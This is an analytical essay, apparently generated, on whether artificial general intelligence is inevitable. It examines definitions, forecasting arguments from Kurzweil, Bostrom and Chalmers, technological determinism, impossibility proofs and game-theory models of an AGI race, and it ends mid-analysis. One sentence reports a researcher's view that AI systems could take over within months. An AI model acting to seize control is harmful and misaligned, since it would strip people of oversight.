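# Whether AGI is inevitable, and how belief in its inevitability shapes national-security and labour-market policy

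## What the claim that AGI is inevitable says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can do. The term dates from 1997 and at first distinguished such systems from expert systems, which followed hand-written rules within one narrow field. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, independently coined it again in 2001 for a book title, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). In the 2010s, companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began using it for what they were trying to build.

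Many officials, executives and commentators now hold that AGI is inevitable, meaning that somebody will build it whatever governments, companies or the public decide. They reason that AI has improved steadily and will go on improving, that enough improvement amounts to AGI, and that nobody can or will stop it. Calling AGI inevitable is a stronger claim than calling it possible, likely or close, though people often confuse the four.

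### What would count as AGI

Rival definitions put the arrival of AGI in different years. One common definition is a system that can do "almost any cognitive task". *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) critiques a 2025 interview on AI policy that used this definition and several others. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Much paid work is physical, so a system that could do every desk job but could not lift a patient or wire a house would meet the cognitive definition and might not meet OpenAI's. A system that did excellent work only under supervision might also fall short of OpenAI's definition, because the charter requires autonomy.

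Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, sort definitions of AGI by choices such as whether money measures the worth of a task, whether the machine needs a body, and whether it must think as people do or only match their results. They argue that each choice is a judgement about which abilities matter, and that measurement cannot settle it. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, for example, proposed that a machine should have to go into an average American home and make coffee, a test that a program able only to prove theorems would fail.

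A commercial contract led to a definition of AGI in dollars. For years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest backer, included a clause ending Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The two companies therefore needed a definition that lawyers could apply. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, which summarises reporting by The Information, they settled on systems able to generate returns of around $100 billion for early investors. By this definition, when AGI arrives depends on prices and competitors as well as on software. A system that could do every human job might not qualify if rivals sold the same thing at cost.

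The dollar test did not last. *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (Microsoft, 2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Six months later, the two companies had stopped trying to say when AGI begins, although billions of dollars had depended on the answer. *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2026) said that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) takes this to mean that the clause is no longer in force.

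Judgements differed on whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September 2026, was AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that people looking back would probably date the creation of AGI to about now, and perhaps to this model. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, interprets this reply as an admission that AGI has become a marketing term. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a puzzle benchmark on which Astra had just set the record, said that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that the research firm Forrester classed Astra as an early form of competent AGI, while the AGI Society found the published evidence insufficient.

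Others would move the date much further, and little of this dispute is about what Astra can do. For *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (September 2026), Musser interviewed Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google. He and Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that AGI was already here, because large language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet first.

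On the loosest of these definitions, AGI had arrived by 2023, so the claim that it is inevitable is informative only on a demanding definition, such as "almost any cognitive task". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) tries to make that standard measurable. It uses adapted human psychological tests to compare AI systems with a well-educated adult in ten cognitive domains, such as reasoning and memory. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with severe deficits in long-term memory. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human" is not a fixed standard, since people differ in education, culture and access to tools. This is a serious objection for anyone who wants to date AGI's arrival precisely. It matters less here, because a system that could do all the cognitive work of nearly any professional would count as AGI on most definitions, whichever humans it was compared with.

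### Possible, likely, near, inevitable

AGI is possible if no law of nature or permanent engineering obstacle rules it out, though *Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites commentators who deny that anyone could ever reach it. Calling AGI likely gives it a probability, which means little without a date or an explicit "ever", while calling it near gives a date. Calling it inevitable means that it will arrive whichever realistic choices people make.

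A person can think AGI is very near without thinking it is inevitable. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving". (Superintelligence usually means AI far beyond the best humans, but it may now mean much less in American government documents. In September President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the word for AI in general while keeping the old legal definition, according to Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026).) Wang went on to call it "lazy" thinking to treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to develop it safely, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. The next day he added that "this path is not inevitable", in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep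 The Future Human* gives reasons to expect AGI soon and makes a concrete proposal for preventing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause, which there would be little point in asking for if he thought no decision could matter.

A person can also consistently believe that AGI is inevitable but distant. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates views about AI's direction from views about its speed and scale. Someone who accepts the direction but doubts the speed might expect AGI in eighty years and still think nothing could prevent it.

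How close AGI is has some bearing on whether it is inevitable. If AGI is close, governments have less time to organise a halt, but its closeness also frightens people into demanding one. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that within a day of Wang's first post, members of Congress were calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

### The inference and its evidence

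Written out, the argument for inevitability has four steps.

1. AI capability has risen steadily.
2. It will keep rising.
3. Enough of that rise is AGI.
4. Nobody can or will stop it.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a November 2026 essay by the economics writer Noah Smith, states the claim unusually plainly. Smith writes about an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself at ever greater speed, but the reasoning also applies to AGI. He writes that everyone agrees capabilities are improving at a steady, rapid rate, and argues that if some level of capability would set off an explosion, AI will reach it. Halving the pace of progress would only move the date from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. Preventing the explosion would take a complete halt, which he does not believe anyone could engineer. He quotes the novelist Vernor Vinge, who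 wrote in 1993 that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", because each advance in automation gives such a large competitive advantage that a country which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

The first step of the argument, that capability has risen, is the best supported. Researchers have measured it with test scores, composite indices of those scores, and estimates of the length of task that a model can complete. These measurements are less solid than they look. For example, Live Science notes that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's puzzle benchmark, with one set of supporting software and 62.7% with another.

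Whether the rise will continue depends on what drives it, namely money, chips, electricity, data and ideas. Past test scores are weak evidence about any of these. Noahpinion describes an ongoing dispute about them. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, guesses that AI itself caused most of the recent acceleration of progress at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. If rising costs dominate, progress will slow unless spending keeps climbing, but if the effect METR describes dominates, AI may supply part of the research effort that further progress needs.

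The third step, that enough of the rise is AGI, depends partly on the definition of AGI and partly on whether the rising score measures the right thing. Suppose a capability score stands at C and gains r points a year, and AGI lies at T. The score reaches T in (T − C) / r years. Halving r doubles the wait, but the score still gets there, which is Smith's point about slowing down. However, a score can rise forever without reaching T. If it starts at 50 and each year closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 80, it improves every year and never reaches 90. An average can also climb for a long time while one of its components, such as long-term memory, hardly improves. To conclude that a rising score will lead to AGI, one has to show that the score has no ceiling below T and that T on this scale really is AGI.

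The last step of the claim is that no one can or will stop AI development, and benchmarks provide no evidence about it. The relevant evidence comes from studying rivalry between states and firms, earlier technologies that governments restrained or failed to restrain, and what voters and officials want. Critics suspect that people accept this step because it is often repeated. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in 2025 that talk of AGI adds a "veneer of inevitability" by suggesting that if one company does not get there another will, and that this gives governments an excuse to do nothing. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes inevitability as a story that technology leaders push. They may well profit from the story, which doesn't make it false but is a good reason to ask for evidence about whether anyone can or will stop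 development, separate from the evidence about progress.

### Why a trend cannot deliver the conclusion

People often reduce the argument to the claim that AGI will come if the trend continues. That claim can be true even if the trend stops. Similarly, a saver who pays £500 a month into an account will have put in £60,000 after ten years if she carries on, but this calculation is no evidence that she will. To conclude that AGI will come, one also needs evidence that the trend will continue.

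A trend in AI capability, like a trend in someone's savings, reflects what people did. They bought chips, hired researchers and built data centres, and they had permission to do so. A forecast that the trend will continue therefore assumes that people will keep doing these things and be allowed to, so it cannot show that human decisions make no difference.

Probabilities make the gap visible. The following numbers are illustrative and estimate nothing. Let the chance that progress continues be 0.85. Let the chance that it then reaches AGI be 0.8, and the chance that nobody then stops it be 0.9. Each figure assumes that the stage before it has gone AGI's way, so multiplying them is legitimate:

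0.85 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.612

Somebody who finds every stage probable should put the chance of AGI by this route at about 61%. That is likely, and it leaves nearly two chances in five of some other result. For the product to reach 95%, each of the three figures would have to average about 98%. (The 61% leaves out other routes. Progress might stall for twenty years and then resume with a new method, so the total chance of AGI at any date is somewhat higher.)

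Even a high product would not make AGI inevitable, because the 0.9 is a forecast of what people will choose. If the large powers agreed on a halt and that figure fell to 0.3, the product would fall to about 0.2, and their decision would have made AGI unlikely. Anyone who calls AGI inevitable therefore has to claim that no achievable decision could lower the figure much. Vinge makes this claim outright, but it does not establish inevitability on its own. If the chance that nobody stops AGI is raised from 0.9 to 1, as he would have it, the product is still 0.68, because he claimed that the Singularity will happen *if it can*, and whether it can remains uncertain.

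### What remains once "whether" drops out

A government that accepts that AGI is inevitable has no reason to debate whether anyone should build it, and is left asking who will have it first and what will happen to work. A familiar argument against slowing down, "if we don't do it, China will", assumes that China would continue regardless and that coming second would be harmful. Critics quoted in Common Dreams reply that China worries about the same dangers, and that it is premature to give up on an agreement before trying for one. The question about work follows almost directly from OpenAI's definition of AGI, because a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work would compete with them for most jobs. Cost, law and customers' preferences would still affect how many of those jobs employers gave to it.

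Some people still treat whether AGI will be built as an open question. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit developing superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI work until federal safety rules exist.

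## Must a possible technology be built? The theoretical arguments

Test scores are evidence that AI has improved, but they don't show that it must keep improving or that nobody could stop it. To support those claims, several writers use general arguments about technology, some of them decades older than today's AI systems. Each argument supports one or two of the four steps and assumes the others. Some researchers, by contrast, claim to have proved that AGI is out of reach.

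### Curves that add up

According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), in 1983 Vernor Vinge, the novelist whom Noah Smith quotes, was the first to state in print that a technological singularity was inevitable. The singularity is the point at which machines more intelligent than people change human life beyond recognition. Vinge was more certain that it would happen than about how, and he thought the technical route was unimportant. Ten years later, in a paper for NASA, he gave three reasons to expect it: technological progress keeps accelerating, intelligent machines will design still more intelligent ones, and people will compete to build them first.

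Acceleration supports step 2, that capability will keep rising, and competition supports step 4, that nobody can or will stop it. The idea that intelligent machines will design better ones mostly concerns what happens once machines are very capable, so it gives little reason to think they will become that capable.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil did most to develop the argument from acceleration. In his account, a single technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then fast, then levelling off as it nears its limits. Before it levels off, another technology with a steeper curve takes over. Kurzweil calls the result the law of accelerating returns, and holds that the series of technologies grows exponentially even though each one levels off.

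The arithmetic works only on a particular assumption. Suppose that each technology takes ten years to mature and adds twice as much capability as the one before. After n technologies the total is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1

so capability roughly doubles every ten years. If each technology adds only as much as its predecessor, the total is n, which is a straight line. If each adds half as much as its predecessor, the total climbs forever and never reaches 2. The S-curves add up to an exponential only if every successor arrives on time and is bigger than the last, and that is the thing in dispute.

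Kurzweil's evidence is a pattern of acceleration that he traces from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang, through the evolution of brains, to a predicted merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s. But anyone tracing such a pattern has to choose the milestones, and recent ones are easier to think of than ancient ones, which by itself makes history seem to speed up.

Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of Kurzweil's data, thinks the supposed exponential is the middle of one large S-curve. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the curve will take to flatten. This is hard to settle by looking at the curve. In the standard S-curve, the percentage growth rate at level x is proportional to 1 − x/K, where K is the ceiling, so something that has reached 5% of its ceiling is still growing at 95% of its original rate. Forecasters have erred in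 both directions. The historian Henry Adams extrapolated from coal production and expected technological progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in 2005 and expected it to level off at around 72%, but Fisher and Severini point out that it is now about 92% in the United States.

The evidence on how much effort progress takes is better. A 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and other economists, which Fisher and Severini cite, suggests that research productivity halves about every 13 years. If so, researchers have to double their total effort every 13 years to keep progress at the same pace.

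Kurzweil's law concerns technology as a whole. Even if he is right, total capability could double every decade through batteries, vaccines and faster chips while AI stayed short of AGI. The law gives general support to step 2, but the step from there to AGI needs other arguments.

### Everything that can be built

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed the "technological completion conjecture", which holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them.

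The condition requires only that research in general continue. A world that banned AGI but carried on with medicine, physics and ordinary software would meet it. If AGI is possible and counts as an important basic capability, the conjecture implies that such a ban will eventually fail, which is a strong claim about step 4.

The conjecture is plausible because it allows unlimited time. If a ban has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting five centuries, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 and 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007. Any constant risk, however small, makes collapse almost certain given enough time. But the risk could fall as governments got better at detecting violations. If the chance of collapse were 10% in the first century and halved in each later one, the ban would have about an 81% chance of lasting forever. The conjecture holds only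 if the risk does not fall in this way, which nobody has shown.

Bostrom allowed that the conjecture could be false. Some possible technology might be too hard to develop with any amount of effort, or people might never develop it even if research continued. He was similarly cautious about the "posthumanity" he expected advanced technology to bring. It required present trends to continue and superintelligence to be feasible, and Fisher and Severini report that he thought both were likely but not guaranteed.

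The conjecture does not specify when a technology will be built. A ban that held for five hundred years and then failed would be consistent with it, so a government cannot use it to determine whether AGI can be prevented this century. Yet people use "somebody will build it eventually" as a reason to build it now.

### "Absent defeaters"

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument for superintelligence with more care than most of its supporters. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses three premises:

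1. There will be human-level AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is human-level AI, AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, superintelligence will follow soon after, absent defeaters.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He defines superintelligence as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The first premise concerns AGI, although Chalmers sets a slightly different bar, a system at least as intelligent as an average person.

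Chalmers supports the first premise with an argument from brain emulation, which means simulating the brain closely enough to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. He argues that the brain is a machine (a system of parts that interact according to laws), that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that a successful emulation would be a human-level AI. Critics have attacked each part of this argument. The physicist Roger Penrose argued that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can capture. Chalmers answers that engineers could then build artificial systems that use the same processes. John Searle argued that a perfect behavioural copy might still lack a mind. Chalmers sidesteps this objection by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, since a system that acted with superhuman intelligence would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

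If this is right, no barrier in principle lies between present AI and human-level AI. That supports step 3, the claim that enough of the rise would amount to AGI, by removing one reason to expect a ceiling. It does not show that the methods now improving will lead there. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat more than half and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

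Chalmers covers every way AI might be stopped with the phrase "absent defeaters". He defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. He names disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A nuclear war might destroy the chip industry, people might lose interest, or they might decide that a singularity would be bad and forbid the research that leads to it.

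Chalmers also sorts defeaters into motivational ones, where people aren't motivated enough to build the system, and situational ones, where circumstances stop them. A deliberate ban can be both. It is motivational for the legislature that passes it, whose members could allow the research but prefer not to, and situational for a company that wants to go ahead. Individual companies' strong incentives to continue are therefore no objection to a ban, provided that whoever can overrule them has a different incentive.

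Chalmers defines defeaters narrowly, so his argument doesn't reduce to the truism that anything will happen if nothing prevents it. If people tried as hard as they could for centuries, in good conditions, and failed because the problem was too difficult, their failure would refute his conclusion rather than count as a defeater. His conclusion is therefore a real claim about what people will be able to do, but he adds that nothing within the study of AI can exclude the defeaters. To show that AGI is inevitable, someone would have to exclude them on other grounds.

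### Is technology discovered or chosen?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), writing for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, argue in *The future of AI is already written* that physical constraints and economic incentives fix civilisation's course. Humanity, they write, "will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever anyone chooses. They compare this course to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop from reaching the bottom. They conclude that machines will take over virtually all human jobs.

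One historical argument for inevitability is that inventors often arrive at the same technology independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that such multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

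The other evidence is convergence between societies that had no contact. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than ten thousand years, yet both had irrigation, cities on rectangular grids, a concept of zero, currency, tax officials and a professional army. Barnett and colleagues infer that a given problem often has only one efficient solution, which any society will find.

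Independent invention is good evidence that no single inventor matters much. If Bell had given up in 1875, the world would still have had telephones. But Bell and Gray were both trying to make one, under laws that rewarded whoever succeeded. We can't infer from their case what happens when the people who could build something agree not to, or when a government forbids it. The examples are also a biased sample, because a technology that several people could have invented but nobody did leaves no patent filings. A list of inventions will therefore always make invention look hard to prevent.

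The evidence from separated societies is weaker than it first appears. Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. This is usually explained by their lack of animals to pull carts, but people can push wheelbarrows, and the Incas had llamas yet loaded cargo onto their backs. Greek craftsmen built a geared device for astronomical calculation in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Drago concludes that societies either have some choice about which technologies to pursue or often fail to find the best one, both of which contradict the claim that technologies arrive in a fixed order.

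A determinist can answer that wheels and gearing eventually reached everyone. Drago calls this unfalsifiable, and as a claim about all technologies it is, because any absence can count as a delay. The answer also weakens the determinist's case, because if chance and preference can hold back a useful device for fifteen centuries, they can affect everything that present governments might care about.

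Barnett and colleagues narrow their claim when discussing technologies that governments did restrain. They say that nuclear power had good substitutes and that human cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage. They argue that nobody can forgo a technology that offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". Drago also objects to this narrower claim, arguing that one could call any abandoned technology insufficiently advantageous after the fact. The objection is only partly fair, because the claim can be tested if one decides beforehand which technologies qualify. Almost anybody would judge that AGI qualifies, but few technologies in history have met that standard, so there are few cases to test the claim against.

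Drago offers renewable energy as an example of people successfully changing the course of technology. Coal and oil were cheaper for a long time, but governments subsidised the alternatives until they could compete. This shows that people can change which technology succeeds, but it gives less support to the idea that they can prevent AGI altogether, because coal and oil came first and still power much of the world.

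Determinists also treat humanity's ability to coordinate as constant. Past societies often failed to control inventions because they were isolated, ignorant of one another's work or at war. States can change those conditions through inspection, trade rules and alliances, so past failures are limited evidence about future attempts. AI developers also differ from the telephone's inventors in 1876, who could work from a workshop, because a leading AI model needs data centres full of specialised chips.

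Mechanize has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Its essay ends by inviting software engineers to join the company and "help accelerate the inevitable". Drago points out that AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of able researchers, and that an engineer with doubts about automating everyone's job is easier to hire if she thinks refusing would change nothing. He also argues that people who truly believed in inevitability would not need to recruit. This second argument fails, because someone can think an outcome is certain and still want it sooner. But it does draw attention to a significant concession by Barnett and colleagues, who accept that delay may be possible and ask people to help change the date.

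### Selection by competition

Barnett and colleagues combine two theories that should be kept separate. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, draws on a 2015 article by the political scientist Allan Dafoe to distinguish strong technological determinism from a weaker form. In the strong form, technology develops by its own internal logic and determines how society changes. In the weaker form, society also influences technology, but technical momentum still dominates. The "tech tree" of Barnett and colleagues, in which each invention rests on earlier ones, belongs with the strong form. Prerequisites limit what people can build, since nobody could make a telescope before somebody had learned to grind lenses, but they do not make anyone build it. The military historian Alex Roland, whom Jedlička also discusses, says that an invention opens a door and people decide whether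 to go through it.

Dafoe's proposal, which he called military–economic adaptationism, explains why people might adopt a technology even if most would rather not. States and firms that adopt a technology that makes them richer or stronger outgrow, outsell or conquer the others, and some of the others copy them to survive. Eventually the technology is everywhere. Nobody has to believe in it, and it needs no will of its own, because competition removes those who abstain. Dafoe thought this kind of determinism holds best for large populations over long periods, and that politics and accident matter much more within a single society over a few years.

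How fast this works depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose that countries with a tenth of the world economy adopt a technology and grow by 5% a year, while the rest refuse it and grow by 2%. The adopters need about 76 years to make up half the world economy. If the technology lets them grow by 20% a year, they need less than 14. These figures are illustrative, but they show why the words "quick" and "overwhelming" matter so much to the argument. A modest advantage gives the countries that refuse it two or three generations to negotiate, set tariffs or change their minds.

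This is the best theoretical support for step 4. Unlike strong determinism, in which technology follows its own logic and no treaty could affect it, this argument leaves governments a way to intervene. If competition drives technology, an agreement that weakens the competition also weakens the pressure to build. Whether rivals can reach and keep such an agreement is a question for models of rivalry.

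The selection argument also has a gap when applied to AGI, because competition can reward countries for using a technology only once it exists. Until someone builds AGI, those racing for it are acting on beliefs about what it will do. Jet engines spread because they worked, but a race to build the first AGI could begin, and continue for years, even if its advantages turned out to be small.

### A proof that AGI is out of reach

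Some cognitive scientists reject the inference from possibility to inevitability before the question of competition arises. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that nobody can feasibly create human-like AI by machine learning. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, and so that AGI is possible in principle, but argue that finding the right program would take an astronomical amount of time and data.

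They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, each a pair consisting of a situation and what a person did in it. The data contain no errors. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit, that chooses a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance:

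Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of behaviours that people might show in s, and n is the length of the description of s. If there are 100 possible behaviours and people might show five of them, guessing succeeds 5% of the time. Dr. Ingenia has to beat that by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as descriptions get longer, though not too fast. She only has to succeed with a probability that is not negligible.

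The proof works by contradiction. It uses a problem in which one is given examples, with a guarantee that either a short program predicts them perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and must decide which is true. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is intractable, which means roughly that the work required grows explosively with the size of the problem. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method. She could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and if repeated attempts all failed, none does. Her method would solve Hirahara's problem efficiently, which is impossible, so she cannot have such a method.

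Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the flaw in the proof's assumption about where the examples come from. In Dr. Ingenia's task as described, they come from human behaviour, but the proof allows them to come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. A method might learn human behaviour very well and fail on some of those other sources, such as the output of a cryptographic function designed to look random. Hirahara's result rules out a method that learns everything, but building AGI doesn't require such a method.

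Guerzhoy points out that the proof uses no fact about human behaviour, so the same proof would show that no machine can learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Machines learned to do this years ago. The same reasoning would also imply that sorting pictures into bright and dark is intractable. Learning succeeds in such cases because the data have structure and the method has a suitable inductive bias, a built-in tendency to look for some patterns rather than others. Networks designed for images, for example, suit the structure of natural images.

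One might defend the proof by saying that people can carry out every algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour includes the unlearnable cases. Guerzhoy answers that it is far from obvious that people can do this. Learning may also become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps a person writes down.

His objection succeeds against the theorem as a claim about AGI. To repair the theorem, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and then show that behaviour fitting that description is hard to learn. Van Rooij and colleagues respond to the evidence of impressive AI systems by saying that their likeness to humans disappears under rigorous testing and that they are wrong in exponentially many situations. That response depends on the theorem, so it cannot be used to defend the theorem.

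Their point about the word "inevitable" is stronger. They argue that claiming a search is bound to succeed requires showing that a feasible way of conducting it exists and that we have it. Nobody has shown this for AGI. Guerzhoy agrees that there is no proof of inevitability, and he does not claim that human behaviour is learnable. The missing proof, which belongs to step 3, is a problem for anyone who calls AGI inevitable rather than likely.

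In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) go further and call AGI mathematically impossible. They argue that human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, and that they live in non-ergodic surroundings, where past statistics need not hold in the future. Chalmers's emulation argument requires that a computer can in principle simulate any physical process, which Landgrebe and Smith reject. They also dismiss rising benchmark scores as the product of contaminated training data and badly built tests.

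The unpredictability of people is a poor reason to think that machines cannot match them. No model can predict the weather in London three months from now, but a model can produce weather that is typical of London. Similarly, an emulated brain would have to act about as competently as a particular person, but would not have to do exactly what that person would have done. People also manage, with a finite physical brain, in a changing world that their past experience does not fully represent. Landgrebe and Smith have to give a reason beyond unpredictability why no artificial system could do the same.

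### Questions that data do not settle

Fisher and Severini think disputes like these last because they are not really about technology. They identify three questions that anyone who predicts AI's long-term course has to answer, and argue that none of the answers can be proved scientifically.

People disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology and whether they could recognise it if it did. Someone who thinks intelligence is essentially biological will not accept any test score as evidence of AGI. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, which settles the question for policy because employers and generals care about what a system does. But it settles the question only by definition, and the disputes over whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI show that people still choose different definitions.

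Forecasters disagree about how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict. Kurzweil sees a pattern in billions of years of history and extends it decades into the future. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who doubts the larger claims for AI, deliberately limited his forecast of its economic effects to ten years. More data would not settle this, because they disagree about whether the distant past is evidence at all.

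Fisher and Severini compare the growth of innovations with the growth of bottlenecks, the obstacles that hold progress back. If innovations grow faster, progress reinforces itself and becomes exponential, leading to something like a singularity. If both grow at the same rate, progress is steady. If bottlenecks grow faster, each advance takes more effort than the last and technology stagnates. Fisher and Severini understate how much data can help show which case holds. Falling research productivity is evidence of growing bottlenecks, and AI that sped up research would be evidence the other way. They also ask too much of people who expect AGI by requiring them to show that progress will stay exponential. Smith's point about halving the pace implies that steady progress could be enough to reach AGI.

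Their argument about what the belief does is stronger. People who think AGI is coming whatever they do, and that whoever builds it first will gain most, have a strong reason to build it quickly. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed that it was. Jedlička gives the classic example of a self-fulfilling belief, a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Belief cannot make an impossible machine possible, but it can create the funding and rivalry that step 4 takes as given. It has this effect only where each competitor thinks that stopping alone would leave it worse off.

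## Does competition leave a choice? Models of rivalry

Competitors usually say they can't stop alone because "if we do not build it, they will". This is also the most common argument for step 4, the claim that nobody can or will stop AGI. Whether it works depends on what each side gains by racing, as a simple game-theory model shows.

Two countries each decide whether to race for AGI or hold back, without knowing the other's decision. The table gives invented payoffs for one of them, and the other faces the same choice.

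| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

A country that expects its rival to race should race too, because 2 is better than 0. If it expects restraint it should hold back, because 4 is better than 3. Let q be the probability it gives to the rival holding back. Then it expects

- from holding back: 4q
- from racing: 3q + 2(1 − q) = q + 2

Holding back is at least as good as racing only if q is at least 2/3. A government that is 60% confident its rival will hold back expects a payoff of 2.4 from holding back and 2.6 from racing, so it races, even though both countries would prefer that neither did.

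A government that thinks AGI is inevitable expects its rival to build it regardless, so its q is close to zero. If both governments think this, both race and end with 2, and each sees the other's racing as proof that it was right. With the same payoffs but more trust, both would have ended with 4. This is how the belief that Fisher and Severini describe could become self-fulfilling. Even if only one government holds the belief, the other has to race once it knows this.

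If the lone racer gets 5 instead of 3, racing yields 5q + 2(1 − q) = 3q + 2, which is more than the 4q from restraint for every possible q. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best to race whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. Belief makes no difference here, since even a government certain of its rival's restraint would race. Disagreements about whether competition leaves a choice are mostly about whether the lone racer's payoff is 3 or 5, and whether anyone could verify an agreement.

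### Is the lone racer's prize 3 or 5?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, derive a condition that separates the two games. Each country develops AI at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace that neglects risk. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which covers accidents, misuse and war. When only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x, below one half, of getting there first. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

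(½ − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is a country's gain from accelerating alone, which is the increase in its chance of winning multiplied by the difference in value between winning and losing. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain is 2. If c is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, both can stay at the baseline pace, since neither gains by accelerating alone. But mutual acceleration is also stable, because once one country accelerates, the other incurs c whether or not it accelerates too.

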